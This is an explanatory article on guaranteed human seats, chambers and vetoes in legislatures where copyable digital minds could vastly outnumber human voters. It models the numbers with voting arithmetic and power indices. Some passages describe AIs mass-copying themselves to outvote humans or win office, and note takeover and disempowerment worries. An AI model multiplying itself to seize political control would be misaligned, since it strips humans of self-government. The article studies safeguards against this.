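# Reserved chambers and guaranteed seats for humans in legislatures shared with digital minds

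## Why might humans need guaranteed places in a legislature?

If digital minds could vote and be copied cheaply, humans might become a tiny part of the electorate without any human losing the right to vote. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. It may be an AI or an upload, which is made by copying the structure of a particular human brain. A constitution could guarantee humans some seats, a chamber of their own or a veto, whatever their numbers. No legislature of this kind has ever existed, so the evidence on how one would work is indirect. It comes from the history of constitutions that protected outnumbered groups, the mathematics of voting, and philosophical argument about who is owed what.

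The case for guaranteed human seats assumes that some digital minds would have a claim to political rights. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, support this premise by imagining Emma, an AI with a cognitive makeup like an ordinary adult's, who lives under legal and economic rules but has no say over them. Emma appears to have whatever interest a human has in taking part in politics. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that a person is anyone capable of a sense of justice and a conception of the good. They argue that an AI could in principle have both capacities without feeling anything, though they think no current system does. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, disagree. They argue that the kind of personhood humans have requires a unified consciousness that endures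 over time, which they think current neural networks are unlikely to have. The dispute is unresolved, but this section assumes the premise is true because the voting problem arises only if it is.

### Copying and one person, one vote

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds could multiply much faster than humans, because software can be copied exactly and quickly if there is hardware to run it on. People will keep building that hardware as long as the minds' output pays for it. The digital population could then grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population would in several centuries. Ordinary democratic principles would then entitle the digital supermajority to political control, including control of transfer payments and property law.

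Their example of a universal basic income shows what humans stand to lose. If every citizen has an equal claim to the payment and the digital population keeps growing, the payment per head falls towards what a digital mind needs to keep running, which is probably far less than what a human needs for food. A majority could bring this about by voting sincerely for equal treatment, without disliking humans.

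Swamping is the loss of a group's electoral influence because other voters have become far more numerous. Human groups have swamped one another before, through migration or higher birth rates, but this took decades and required raising children. Digital minds could do it much faster. In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines a wealthy AI person, Robo-Elon, who makes a million duplicates, all mature adults from the start, just in time to register for the November elections. Schwitzgebel thinks a duplicate probably deserves the same legal protection, health care and free speech as the original, and that a duplicate without a vote is not the original's equal. But if the duplicates can vote, Robo-Elon has bought a million votes for the price of the hardware. Making duplicates just before a census could also shift legislative seats wherever they are allocated by population.

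Digital minds could outnumber human voters without plotting to do so. Alexander and Caviola (2026), writing in the magazine AI Frontiers, point out that a single company could manufacture the voters. Humans could also be swamped without anyone manipulating the election. If rival AIs made huge numbers of copies whose votes cancelled out, humans would still be a tiny share of the electorate. Guaranteed human places would remedy only this second situation, and they would not help a digital citizen whose neighbour makes a million duplicates.

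Copying also makes voters hard to count. One person, one vote assumes that persons are separate and countable, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt there is a clear answer to how many persons make up a system that can duplicate itself and then merge with its duplicates. Such a mind could split into a thousand copies before an election, cast a thousand votes, and merge back into one afterwards. Schwitzgebel also asks whether a mind that runs at a tenth of human speed to save money deserves a tenth of a vote.

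### Why waiting periods and copying limits only buy time

An obvious fix is to make new minds wait before they vote. Schwitzgebel considers eighteen years, which seems excessive for minds that are already adults, and then seven, a typical wait for immigrants who want citizenship. A seven-year wait could still lead to political chaos after a few election cycles. Even if the law limited every AI person to one duplicate a year, the population could double every year and be 1,024 times as large after ten years.

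Combining the two rules does not help much. Let a country begin with N digital minds, each of which makes one copy a year, and let a copy wait w years for the vote. After t years, once t is larger than w, the digital electorate is

N × 2^(t − w).

A waiting period before new digital minds can vote delays growth in the number of digital voters but does not slow it. If there are one million digital minds at the start and 100 million human voters, then with no waiting period, digital voters outnumber humans in year 7 and outnumber them a thousand to one in year 17. A seven-year wait moves those dates to years 14 and 24, and an eighteen-year wait moves them to years 25 and 35.

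The science fiction writer Eric James Stone, in *Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences*, an undated blog post, describes how AIs could outvote humans even if they had to be eighteen to vote. A seventeen-year-old AI that wants to be president of the United States makes 250 million copies of itself. Eighteen years later, it is thirty-five and eligible for the office, the copies are eighteen and eligible to vote, and it wins even if every human votes against it. Stone assumes, plausibly, that the copies would still have similar personalities, though they would have diverged somewhat by then.

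Limiting each mind to one copy per decade would delay the change further, but the million digital minds would still overtake the humans in seventy years, within the lifetime of people already born. Growth could be slower, since these figures assume that every mind uses its allowance and that nobody deletes any. Shulman and Bostrom think frequent deletion is quite possible, because owners of hardware would have reason to replace obsolete minds with better ones. But frequent deletion raises another objection to the waiting period, because a seven-year wait would disenfranchise any mind that lasts only two years.

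A fixed ceiling on the number of digital citizens would stop the growth, but it would have to be enforced indefinitely. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. There are several ways to do either, such as making copies share a single vote. Guaranteed human places are one way of modifying the voting rule, and they have a practical advantage. A rule that gives humans a third of the seats gives them a third whether the country has one billion digital citizens or a hundred billion, so the human share does not depend on settling how to count digital minds. Digital citizens would still have to settle that question to divide the remaining seats among themselves.

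### A country with a thousand digital citizens for every human

The designs are easier to compare using a hypothetical country of 100 million human citizens and 100 billion digital citizens, each of whom casts one vote. The ratio of 1,000 to 1 is an illustration, not a forecast, though Schwitzgebel's one-copy-a-year rule would produce it in a decade if the two groups started at equal size. The example also assumes that the country has agreed on how to count digital citizens.

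Suppose a legislature has 100 seats, distributed in proportion to votes, and every human votes for the same human party. Humans cast 100 million of the 100.1 billion votes, or just under 0.1%. That entitles them to 0.0999 of a seat, which rounds to none. The legislature would need 501 seats for the humans' share to round up to one seat, and 1,001 for it to reach a full seat without rounding.

Humans would be heavily outnumbered even if legislators were elected by district. If the country had 100 districts of equal population, each would hold about a billion citizens, and all the humans in the country could move into one district and still make up only a tenth of its voters. In a national contest, a united human vote could decide the result only if the digital vote split by a margin of under 100 million out of 100 billion.

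So humans can have seats in this legislature only under a rule that departs from equal representation per head. This departure is called malapportionment, which means that some voters have more representatives per head than others. Degressive proportionality is a systematic form of it, in which larger populations get more seats in total but fewer per head. Even a small guarantee is a large departure. One human seat out of 100 would give humans about ten times as many representatives per head as digital citizens, and half the seats would give them a thousand times as many.

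### Four designs

Four arrangements cover most of the ground between a token presence and full control over legislation:

- (A) A fixed share of seats in a single house. These are reserved seats, which only members of a named group may hold, and the share stays the same however the populations change.
- (B) A human chamber with a suspensive veto. A human chamber is a separate house of the legislature in which only humans may sit, and a suspensive veto is a power to delay a law but not to stop it.
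- (C) A human chamber with an absolute veto, a power to stop a law that no other body can override.
- (D) Concurrent majorities on listed subjects. A law on one of those subjects needs a majority among the humans and a majority among the digital minds, counted separately; on everything else a simple majority of the whole is enough.

Suppose a united digital majority introduces a bill to cut the basic income to a level that digital minds can live on but humans cannot. Under A, with 30 human seats out of 100, the bill passes by 70 votes to 30. Under B, the human chamber can delay it for as long as the constitution allows, perhaps a year, before it becomes law. Under C, the human chamber can block it permanently. Under D, the outcome depends on whether the constitution's drafters put transfer payments on the list. D also requires a separate count of human votes, either from members in reserved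 seats or from the human electorate in a referendum, so in practice it would probably be combined with A.

It is a strong assumption that the digital members would all vote together. Shulman and Bostrom observe that digital minds may differ from one another more than humans differ from cats, and 30 human members could have considerable bargaining power if the digital members were divided. On the other hand, C lets humans block every law, including those that 100 billion citizens need and that would not burden humans.

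Each design leaves open who chooses the human members and how to make the guarantee permanent. A separate, humans-only electorate could choose them, or all citizens could vote together, in which case digital voters would pick the humans' representatives. The digital majority could repeal a guarantee in an ordinary statute, so every version needs entrenchment, a rule that makes a law harder to repeal than ordinary laws. Shulman and Bostrom raise much the same practical difficulty when they ask what institutions could indefinitely maintain a policy that protects humans when highly capable machines outnumber and outpace them.

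### The legal position in late 2026

No legislature gives AI systems a vote. Alexander and Caviola report that United States law does not treat them as persons, and that since 2022 legislators in twelve states have introduced bills to keep it that way. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs. These laws have little immediate effect, since AI systems had no rights to lose. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). In September, after Alexander and Caviola had published their count, Kentucky representative Adrielle Camuel was preparing another bill, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

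Delaware is moving in the other direction, though in company law rather than voting. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, described a proposed legal entity through which an AI agent could sign contracts, own property and be sued, within a supervised trial. James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to the state's governor on October 26 to request documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The plan was still a proposal in November, when Quinn (2026) explained it in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Owning property is far from voting, but Hoel and Aguirre regard machine-run companies as a slippery slope towards human disempowerment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is more favourable to property and contract rights for digital people, but it also warns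 that some rights could make a takeover easier.

Public opinion may shift if digital minds appear. In the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median forecast was that 30% of citizens would favour civil rights for them beyond basic protection from harm. Only fifty people answered that question, and it was not specifically about voting, so the forecast is weak evidence of public support for giving digital minds the vote.

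The newest proposal is a California constitutional amendment that would forbid AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. Assembly member Maggy Krell plans to introduce it on December 7, 2026, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). It would need a two-thirds vote in both houses and then voter approval. It is aimed at legislators who rely on software, not at digital citizens with votes of their own, and members could still use AI for research. A law would be invalid if AI had replaced human judgment in creating it, but Krell did not explain how anyone would establish that.

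## What has been proposed, and by whom?

Most proposals for dealing with swamping would leave the legislature as it is and instead withhold the vote from digital minds, reduce the weight of each digital vote, or limit how many digital minds anyone may create. Two ideas come closer to a guaranteed place for humans. Shulman and Bostrom tentatively defend keeping some human privileges, and a 2026 research note would fix the voting power of countries. Neither idea would give humans their own chamber, a quota of seats or a veto.

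### Withholding the vote

The simplest remedy is not to let digital minds vote. Hoel and Aguirre imply this when they oppose AI personhood. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, gives swamping as one reason to deny AIs rights, and would reserve rights, at least in the short term, for conscious humans and the organisations they form.

Hoel and Aguirre do not rule out AI personhood merely because AIs run on silicon, so their exclusion of AIs depends on what kinds of minds people build. They recommend "qualiaphobic" neural networks, which would have as little capacity for consciousness as possible, and they want natural persons to stay in control of AI systems. If developers followed this advice, there might never be an AI with a claim to vote, in which case humans would not need reserved seats. It is less clear what would happen to uploads. Bostrom and Shulman hold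 that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and an upload might remember having voted for decades.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on superintelligence and legal personality, lists some ways the law could exclude AI systems. A state could legislate that only natural persons and their collective institutions may be legal persons. Or it could give AI systems a limited status in areas such as trading and logistics, where they could act for humans but never in their own name. Neither option seems to allow AI systems to vote.

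*personhood for digital minds is good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, favours treating digital minds much like corporations, with market rights and legal liability, and leaving voting rights for further consideration. But Hoel points out that companies can spend money on elections, for example by giving to super PACs (American political committees that can raise unlimited sums), and that an AI running a company could do the same. Withholding the vote would therefore stop digital minds from outvoting humans, but not from influencing politics.

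Exclusion is also hard to defend if some digital minds have a claim to political rights. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad class Emma's lack of a vote as wrongful disenfranchisement. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude that artificial persons would be entitled to full political enfranchisement, but they do not think existing principles can be extended to them unchanged, because those principles assume that citizens are mortal, embodied and roughly equal in power. Rawls thought that people have reason to accept fair terms of cooperation partly because none of them can dominate the rest. An AI that can easily split into many agents may be able to dominate others, and it may not need human cooperation at all. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar therefore call for a new political philosophy.

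### Changing the weight of a vote

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who duplicates themselves might have to share their own voting power with the copies. They argue that if humans could spawn exact duplicates, we would expect constitutional changes to prevent whoever could afford the most voting clones from winning elections. Similar changes may therefore be acceptable for digital minds.

They give the idea one sentence, but it is easy to work out what it would do. If a mind with one vote makes 999 copies and splits the vote equally, each of the thousand has a thousandth of a vote. The total digital vote stays at the number of original minds, which we can call F. With H human voters, the human share of the electorate is

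H / (H + F).

In a country with 100 million humans and 100 billion digital citizens, the result depends on how many originals the digital citizens were copied from, because all copies of one original share a single vote. If there were 100 million originals, humans would have half the votes. If there were only one million, humans would have about 99%. A mind that splits before an election and merges afterwards gains no extra votes, since its fractions add up to one vote.

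Vote-sharing works much less well when the new minds are not copies. If a company designs 100 billion different minds, each gets a full vote and humans are back to 0.1% of the vote. A company could also alter each copy slightly and call it a new mind, so the law would need a test of how different two minds must be. Someone would also have to decide whose vote to divide when an AI is copied. The company has no vote to divide, and dividing the AI's vote seems unfair if it never agreed to the copying. If a deleted copy's fraction returns to the surviving copies, each of them gains a little political power whenever another is deleted.

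*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) offers some philosophical support for vote-sharing, although it is about welfare, not voting. It argues that two copies with the same commitments have the same interests, so the interests at stake do not grow in proportion to the number of copies. If the purpose of a vote is to protect the voter's interests, a thousand identical copies might need only one vote between them. But the copies' interests separate as they diverge, which suggests that their voting power should increase over time. Shulman and Bostrom's rule does not provide for this increase.

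The argument also assumes that a mind's welfare depends on its goals and commitments. If welfare depends on sentience instead, each copy may count separately. Bostrom and Shulman think running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once, other things being equal. On that view, identical copies would have a stronger claim to separate votes.

Bostrom and Shulman also suggest, more narrowly, that copies made by illegal mass replication might face limits on their political power that similar minds with a different origin would not, to reduce the incentive to make them. Such limits would not prevent swamping by legally created digital minds.

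Another way to reduce the weight of a vote is to discount it for uncertainty about whether the voter is a person. Schwitzgebel considers this in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023). If we are 85% confident that an AI system is not a person, we might give it 15% of a human vote. Schwitzgebel argues that this does not solve the problem, because systems that are persons would still lack equal rights, and systems that are not could still do great harm with 15% of a vote each.

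The numbers support the second worry. If each digital citizen's vote counted for 15% of a human's, 100 billion digital citizens would have the equivalent of 15 billion votes, and 100 million humans would have about 0.7% of the total. A fixed discount, like a waiting period, only delays swamping. If every digital mind made one copy a year, a 15% weight would delay it by less than three years.

### Limiting copying

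Shulman and Bostrom use another comparison with humans to defend limits on copying. They argue that if people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes, societies would probably restrict reproduction, because otherwise the welfare system would soon go bankrupt. They say the state could require prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs, or it could issue a fixed quota of reproductive permits.

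A bond and a quota would affect elections quite differently. A bond protects the welfare budget, but it would not stop a rich creator from making a billion voters, and it would be cheap if the minds could earn their own living. A quota limits the number of voters directly, but if the permits were tradable, the rich could still buy most of them and choose who the new voters would be.

Either rule would need a lot of enforcement. Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including privately owned computers. They suggest that a digital mind could do the inspecting, with full access to the machine, then report whether it had found a crime and discard its memories of the inspection. They also worry that someone could create, imprison or mistreat a mind inside a private computer without anyone noticing. A country might therefore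 want this kind of inspection even if it had solved the voting problem some other way.

### Fixing voting power or guaranteeing a share

The clearest proposal to keep a group's political power fixed regardless of its population is about countries. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can) became a de facto world government. It suggests that a coalition of democratic countries should run the project, each with a fixed, weighted vote.

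Countries' votes are weighted because one country, one vote would give each of about 100 smaller countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Fixing the weights addresses a concern closer to the problem of swamping. Countries might soon be able to grow very quickly, using either digital citizens or artificial wombs and robot child-rearers, and under one person, one vote the fastest-growing country could seize power. The note acknowledges that the fixed weights could eventually become very disproportionate. It is a work in progress, and its recommendations are tentative.

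Forethought's proposed coalition is only an analogy for guaranteed human seats, because it protects countries rather than kinds of mind. If digital voters far outnumbered humans in one member country, the country would keep its share of the coalition's votes, but its human citizens would gain nothing. Forethought also wants the arrangement to be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years. A guarantee for humans would be much riskier on those terms, because the digital population might be a thousand times larger by then.

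Shulman and Bostrom suggest that preserving human property rights and social privilege could be defensible as a practical compromise, whether or not it is ideal in moral theory. They do not develop this into a proposal about seats or votes. Their main practical suggestion is to create a supermajority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement.

The figures Bostrom and Shulman give are for resources. In one compromise, humans get 0.01% of all resources and the other 99.99% goes to digital minds that are far better than humans at turning resources into well-being. Humans would still be very rich if digital minds made the economy large enough. In their later paper, they say there is a plausible case that existing humanity should control a significant fraction of natural resources and wealth, such as 10%.

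These figures would make poor quotas for a legislature. In the thousand-to-one country, humans would have 0.1% of the votes under one person, one vote, so a 0.01% share would be worse than no guarantee. A small share of an enormous economy can make everyone rich, but humans with a small share of seats would lose every contested vote, and a legislature that controls property law could take their wealth away.

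### What a complete proposal would have to settle

None of these ideas is a full design for a human chamber, quota or veto. Anyone who wanted to write one into a constitution would have to answer at least six questions:

- What share do humans get, and is it a percentage or a number? Thirty seats are 30% of a house of 100, but if the majority enlarges the house to 1,000 they are only 3%.
- What can the human members do, and does the rule differ for budgets, emergencies and constitutional amendments?
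- Who elects them?
- Who is eligible to sit? The drafters would have to decide about uploads, and about people who have replaced part of their brain with hardware.
- How can the guarantee change, and do humans have to agree separately?
- Who enforces it? A court could strike down a law that ignored the guarantee, but the digital majority might choose the judges.

### Capping digital seats instead

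A constitution could also cap the number of digital members. In a house of 100 where every member is either human or digital, a cap of 70 digital seats is the same as a floor of 30 human seats. But if the law treats uploads as a third group, a cap of 70 on AI members alone does not guarantee humans any seats, because uploads could win the other 30.

A separate, purely advisory chamber for digital minds would be a much weaker concession. Digital minds would get a hearing, but humans would keep all the power to legislate. This might suit a period when people seriously doubted whether any digital mind was a person, but it would be hard to justify once they no longer doubted it.

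None of the authors above proposes a ceiling on digital seats or an advisory chamber. Bostrom and Shulman come closest, recommending that at least the largest AI organisations appoint someone to represent the interests of digital minds. That person would work inside a company, perhaps part-time at first, and would have no role in making law.

### How guaranteed seats compare with the other remedies

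Guaranteed seats for humans let every digital citizen keep a full vote. They also need far less surveillance than a limit on copying digital minds. The state would have to verify who is human, which is difficult in marginal cases, but it would not have to inspect every computer that could hold a mind. Human members could also question ministers, sit on committees and bargain with a divided majority, which a larger human share of the popular vote would not guarantee.

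Vote-sharing and human seats would both be easier to agree on before the copying happens. A country that adopted vote-sharing afterwards would have to take most of a vote away from each of billions of existing voters. Adding human seats afterwards would take away no one's ballot, but it would reduce each digital citizen's influence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some solutions, including agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before AI greatly speeds up technological progress.

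The other remedies can do things that reserved seats cannot. Withholding the vote from digital minds, or keeping their population small enough, leaves humans with a majority, whereas reserving 30 of 100 seats for humans leaves them in a permanent minority. Vote-sharing removes the reason to make copies just to win an election. Limits on copying also protect wages and the basic income, even if no digital mind ever votes.

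Reserved seats also protect humans only in the legislature. They would not affect a referendum or a direct presidential election, so the AI in Stone's story could still win the presidency. A country worried about both problems could reserve some seats for humans and use vote-sharing to elect the president and fill the digital seats.

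## How much power does a fixed share of seats give?

A party with 30% of the seats may have no power over legislation, a third of the power, or more, depending on how the other members divide and how many votes a law needs.

In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, Shapley and Shubik (1954) proposed a way to measure a member's voting power. In their model, the members of a legislature join a coalition in favour of a bill one at a time, in random order. The member whose votes bring the coalition up to the number needed to pass the bill is pivotal. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal, so the indices of all the members add up to 1. A party that always votes together counts as one member with many votes.

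With n members, the index of member i is the sum of

s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!

over every coalition of s other members that loses without i and wins with i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those s members come before i.

Shapley and Shubik wanted to predict how well a proposed system would protect minorities. They warned that a voting rule can easily hide a bias that its drafters neither intended nor suspected. Four years later, the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, adopted a rule with such a bias.

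### Luxembourg's vote

The European Economic Community had six member countries in 1958. In its Council of Ministers, France, Italy and West Germany had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg had a quarter of West Germany's votes but only a tiny fraction of its population, so it was heavily over-represented per head.

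But Luxembourg's vote could never change the result. It would have mattered only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes between them, which was impossible because each had an even number. Luxembourg's index was 0, compared with 0.233 for each of the three large countries and 0.15 each for Belgium and the Netherlands.

*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that this was true only of votes on Commission proposals. For other weighted votes, the treaty also required at least four of the six countries to agree, which gave Luxembourg a little power without any more votes. The three large countries had 12 votes between them but needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg. Luxembourg was pivotal only in that coalition, so its index was 3! × 2! / 6!, or 1/60.

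Luxembourg could also gain power by voting with its neighbours. Suppose the three Benelux countries (Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) settled their position by majority and then cast their five votes together. By the paper's calculation, each country would have a power index of 0.1. Belgium and the Netherlands would lose a third of their power, and Luxembourg, which had none, would now have as much as each of them. A small group of human members might gain in the same way from a pact with a digital party, if they could find one willing to make decisions jointly.

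### Thirty human seats in a house of 100

Suppose a legislature has 100 seats, a law needs 51 votes, and humans hold 30 seats and vote together. If the digital members form one party of 70, that party can pass any law without human votes, and the humans' power index is 0. Adding human seats would make no difference until humans held 50, because even with 49 they would face a digital party of 51 that could pass laws alone.

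If the digital members split into two parties of 35, no bloc has a majority, but any two together do. Whichever bloc joins second is pivotal, so the humans and the two digital parties each have an index of 1/3. The humans would have the same index with only two seats if the digital parties had 49 each.

| Human seats | Digital seats | Votes needed | Human index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | one party of 70 | 51 | 0 |
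| 49 | one party of 51 | 51 | 0 |
| 30 | parties of 50 and 20 | 51 | 1/6 |
| 30 | two parties of 35 | 51 | 1/3 |
| 30 | seven parties of 10 | 51 | 3/8 |
| 30 | 70 independents | 51 | 30/71, or about 0.42 |
| 34 | one party of 66 | 67 | 1/2 |

The humans do best when they are united and the digital members are divided, but the digital parties can remove that advantage by merging. Two parties of 35 have two-thirds of the power between them, and as a single party they would have all of it. A similar situation arises in companies with two equally large shareholders, where the small shareholders have more power per share than the large ones. Shapley and Shubik thought this made the situation highly unstable. Even without merging completely, two digital parties could agree to vote together on bills that affect humans and compete on everything else.

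The human seats could also help smaller digital parties. Without them, a digital party needs 51% of the digital seats to govern alone. With 30 of the 100 seats reserved for humans, it needs 51 of the other 70, or about 73%. Digital citizens who fear domination by one very large family of copies would have a reason of their own to keep the guarantee.

### Blocking with a third of the seats

A group can protect itself with fewer seats if laws need more than a simple majority. In a house of S members where a law needs q votes, S − q + 1 members can block it. If a law needs two-thirds of a 100-seat house, or 67 votes, 34 members can block it.

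With 34 human seats, a united digital party of 66 is one vote short. Neither group can pass a law without the other, so each has a power index of 1/2. With 33 human seats, the digital party would have the 67 votes it needs, and the humans' index would be 0.

A block of exactly 34 human members fails if one of them votes with the digital party. It could also fail if one human is ill and the constitution requires two-thirds of the members present, because the digital party would then have 66 of 99 votes, exactly two-thirds. Forty human seats would be much safer, since seven humans would have to defect.

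Another way to make the block harder to break is to also require a majority of the human members, so that 18 of the 34 would have to defect. This is a form of concurrent majority, which has a mixed record.

The index is 1/2 under both rules only because it treats the 34 humans as one member. If each human instead votes independently and only the digital members are united, the humans together have 1/35 of the power under the two-thirds rule, since the digital party needs only one of them. They have 18/35, or just over half, if a law needs a majority of the human members. This fits Shapley and Shubik's general rule that, when laws need the approval of several bodies, a body's share of the total power increases if laws become easier to block within it.

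The two-thirds rule also lets any 34 digital members block laws that humans want. And blocking protects humans only when the existing law suits them. If the law fixes the basic income at a sum of money and prices double, humans need 33 digital votes to pass a new law raising it. If the basic income depends on an annual budget, blocking the budget could stop the payments.

### Would copies of one mind vote together?

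If digital members always voted together, 30 human seats would give humans no power under simple majority rule. Bostrom and Shulman worry that people could mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, which would let them deliberately create such a voting bloc.

Copies that vote together should not be counted as independent members. Kurz and Napel (2018) show in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value* that the index equals a member's chance of being pivotal only if votes are exchangeable, meaning that the chance of any pattern of votes depends only on how many members vote each way, not on which ones. Exchangeable votes can be correlated, but 70 copies that follow one another and not the humans break the condition. Counting them as 70 independent members would give the humans an index of 0.42, although the humans could never change a result.

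But copies may not stay alike. Schwitzgebel imagines an AI person, Shriya, who makes a duplicate. One works late in a laboratory while the other stays home to raise an AI infant, and over time their memories, values, habits and personalities become very different. They might well come to disagree about childcare subsidies or research funding.

A little disagreement among the digital members would not help the humans much, however. With 30 seats and a simple majority rule, the humans need 20 of the 70 digital members to vote with them to block a bill, and 21 to pass one. Schwitzgebel also describes an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone makes a thousand duplicates to think over a hard decision and nine hundred of them reach the same conclusion. If each digital member likewise had a 10% chance of siding with the humans, independently of the others, the humans would block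 only about one bill in 90,000. At 30%, they would block roughly two in three. Digital members would probably dissent in groups, so these figures only illustrate how sharply the result depends on the amount of disagreement.

Whether digital minds vote together may depend more on shared interests than on shared origins. Digital minds with nothing else in common might all gain from cheaper electricity or from spending less on human food and housing, while copies of one mind could split if some worked for humans and others competed with them. So the humans' index could be 0 on the basic income and 1/3 on most other subjects in the same legislature.

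### What the index does not measure

A group with no power on one subject may be able to gain some by trading its votes on another. Suppose all 70 digital members want to cut the basic income, but they are split 40 to 30 over where to build data centres. The 30 human votes would decide that question. Humans could offer them to whichever side agreed to leave the basic income alone, and the offer might succeed if that side cared more about data centres than about the cut. The index treats each vote separately, so it doesn't account for such bargains.

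A voting power index also ignores who decides what the legislature votes on. Humans with an index of 1/3 would get little from it if a digital speaker never called a vote on their bills. A human who chaired the welfare committee, though, might delay or rewrite a harmful bill that the humans could not defeat in the full house. A constitution that reserves seats could also reserve committee places and some debating time.

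Members can also persuade and inform one another. A digital majority might not realise that a new building standard would make homes too cold for humans, and one human member could point this out. Luxembourg had this kind of influence in the EEC. When France boycotted the Council in 1965, Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, used his good personal relations with the other governments to keep them talking. He then chaired the 1966 meetings and proposed the compromise that when a country's vital interests were at stake, talks would continue until everyone could accept the result.

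Human members might find it hard to play this role if the other members thought much faster. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably run at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, a digital member would have almost six weeks of thinking time in one hour. Digital members could draft, debate and amend a long bill before a human had read the first page. Reserved seats would be worth more if the constitution also required a minimum number of days between a bill's publication and the vote.

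### Do reserved seats change policy?

The best evidence on this question comes from India. Its constitution reserves seats in state assemblies for the scheduled castes, who were historically at the bottom of the caste system and make up about 16% of the population, and for the scheduled tribes, who make up about 8%. Only members of the relevant group can stand for a reserved seat, but everyone in the constituency can vote.

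Pande (2002), in *Can Mandated Political Representation Increase Policy Influence for Disadvantaged Minorities?*, studied 16 states from 1960 to 1992. A group's share of seats is supposed to match its share of the population, so the effect of its seats is hard to separate from the effect of its numbers. Pande used a time lag to separate them. Populations change every year, but the number of reserved seats changes only at the first state election after officials have acted on new census figures. States hold elections in different years, so the same census changed the seats at different times in different states.

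When the scheduled castes' share of seats rose by one percentage point, the share of state government jobs reserved for the two groups rose by about half a point, but spending on welfare programmes for the scheduled castes did not change. A one-point rise in the scheduled tribes' share of seats had no effect on job quotas, but it raised the share of the budget spent on tribal welfare by about one point. Total spending did not rise, and some of the money seems to have come from education. *From quotas to classrooms*, by Owens, Upward and Vinod, reports that the effects on job quotas and tribal welfare were 0.6 and 0.8 points respectively in the version of the study published in 2003.

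The two groups together held only about a fifth of the seats, so a united majority could have outvoted them every time. In Pande's model, if the largest group of legislators decides policy alone, it blocks transfers to the minority. Reserved seats change policy in the model only if minority legislators have some say in the bargaining and parties cannot hold candidates to promises made before the election. The results suggest that both conditions held in India.

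The ruling party would have lost its majority without its scheduled caste members in about 18% of Pande's observations, and without its scheduled tribe members in about 7%. The effects of reserved seats remained after Pande allowed for this, so they did not come only from periods when a government depended on these minority legislators to stay in power.

Other studies of India have had mixed results. Chin and Prakash (2010), in *The Redistributive Effects of Political Reservation for Minorities*, used the same time lag with data up to 2000. One more percentage point of scheduled tribe seats reduced the poverty rate by about 1.1 points, but scheduled caste seats had no effect on poverty. Jensenius (2015) used data on more than 3,100 constituencies to compare reserved and unreserved ones that had been similar in 1971. Thirty years of quotas had no detectable effect on local development or on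 redistribution to the scheduled castes. Interviews with politicians and civil servants suggested that this was because parties were strong and politicians needed other groups' votes.

In 2026, Owens and colleagues compared constituencies that narrowly qualified for a reserved scheduled caste seat with others that narrowly missed. They too found no effect on general development, but they did find a difference in private primary enrolment. India's Right to Education Act of 2010 required private schools to set aside a quarter of their primary places for disadvantaged children, and states enforced it unevenly. After it passed, private primary enrolment was 1.6 percentage points higher in the reserved constituencies, and 0.8 points higher among scheduled caste children. Reserved seats also brought in more women and younger members, so caste may not explain all of the difference.

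These findings are compatible. Pande measured laws and budgets that covered a whole state, while Jensenius measured whether constituencies with reserved seats did better than others. A job quota helps members of a scheduled caste wherever they live, so it would not show up in a comparison of constituencies. For humans in a digital-majority country, statewide policy is the closer parallel, because they would most need to protect national law on property and welfare.

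India is still an optimistic comparison, because its minorities had votes as well as seats. Pande found that job quotas also rose with the scheduled castes' share of the population. An Indian party that ignored the scheduled castes risked losing the support of about 16% of the electorate, while a digital party that ignored humans would risk losing only 0.1% in a country with a thousand digital citizens for every human.

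## How far have democracies over-represented small populations?

Many democracies deliberately over-represent small populations, usually the residents of small states or provinces. Their rules show how large a guarantee of seats for humans could be without exceeding what voters and courts have accepted.

### The European Parliament

Article 14(2) of the Treaty on European Union gives each member state between 6 and 96 seats in the European Parliament. It also requires degressive proportionality, which means larger states get more seats but fewer per person. A European Council decision applies this principle to the seat numbers before rounding.

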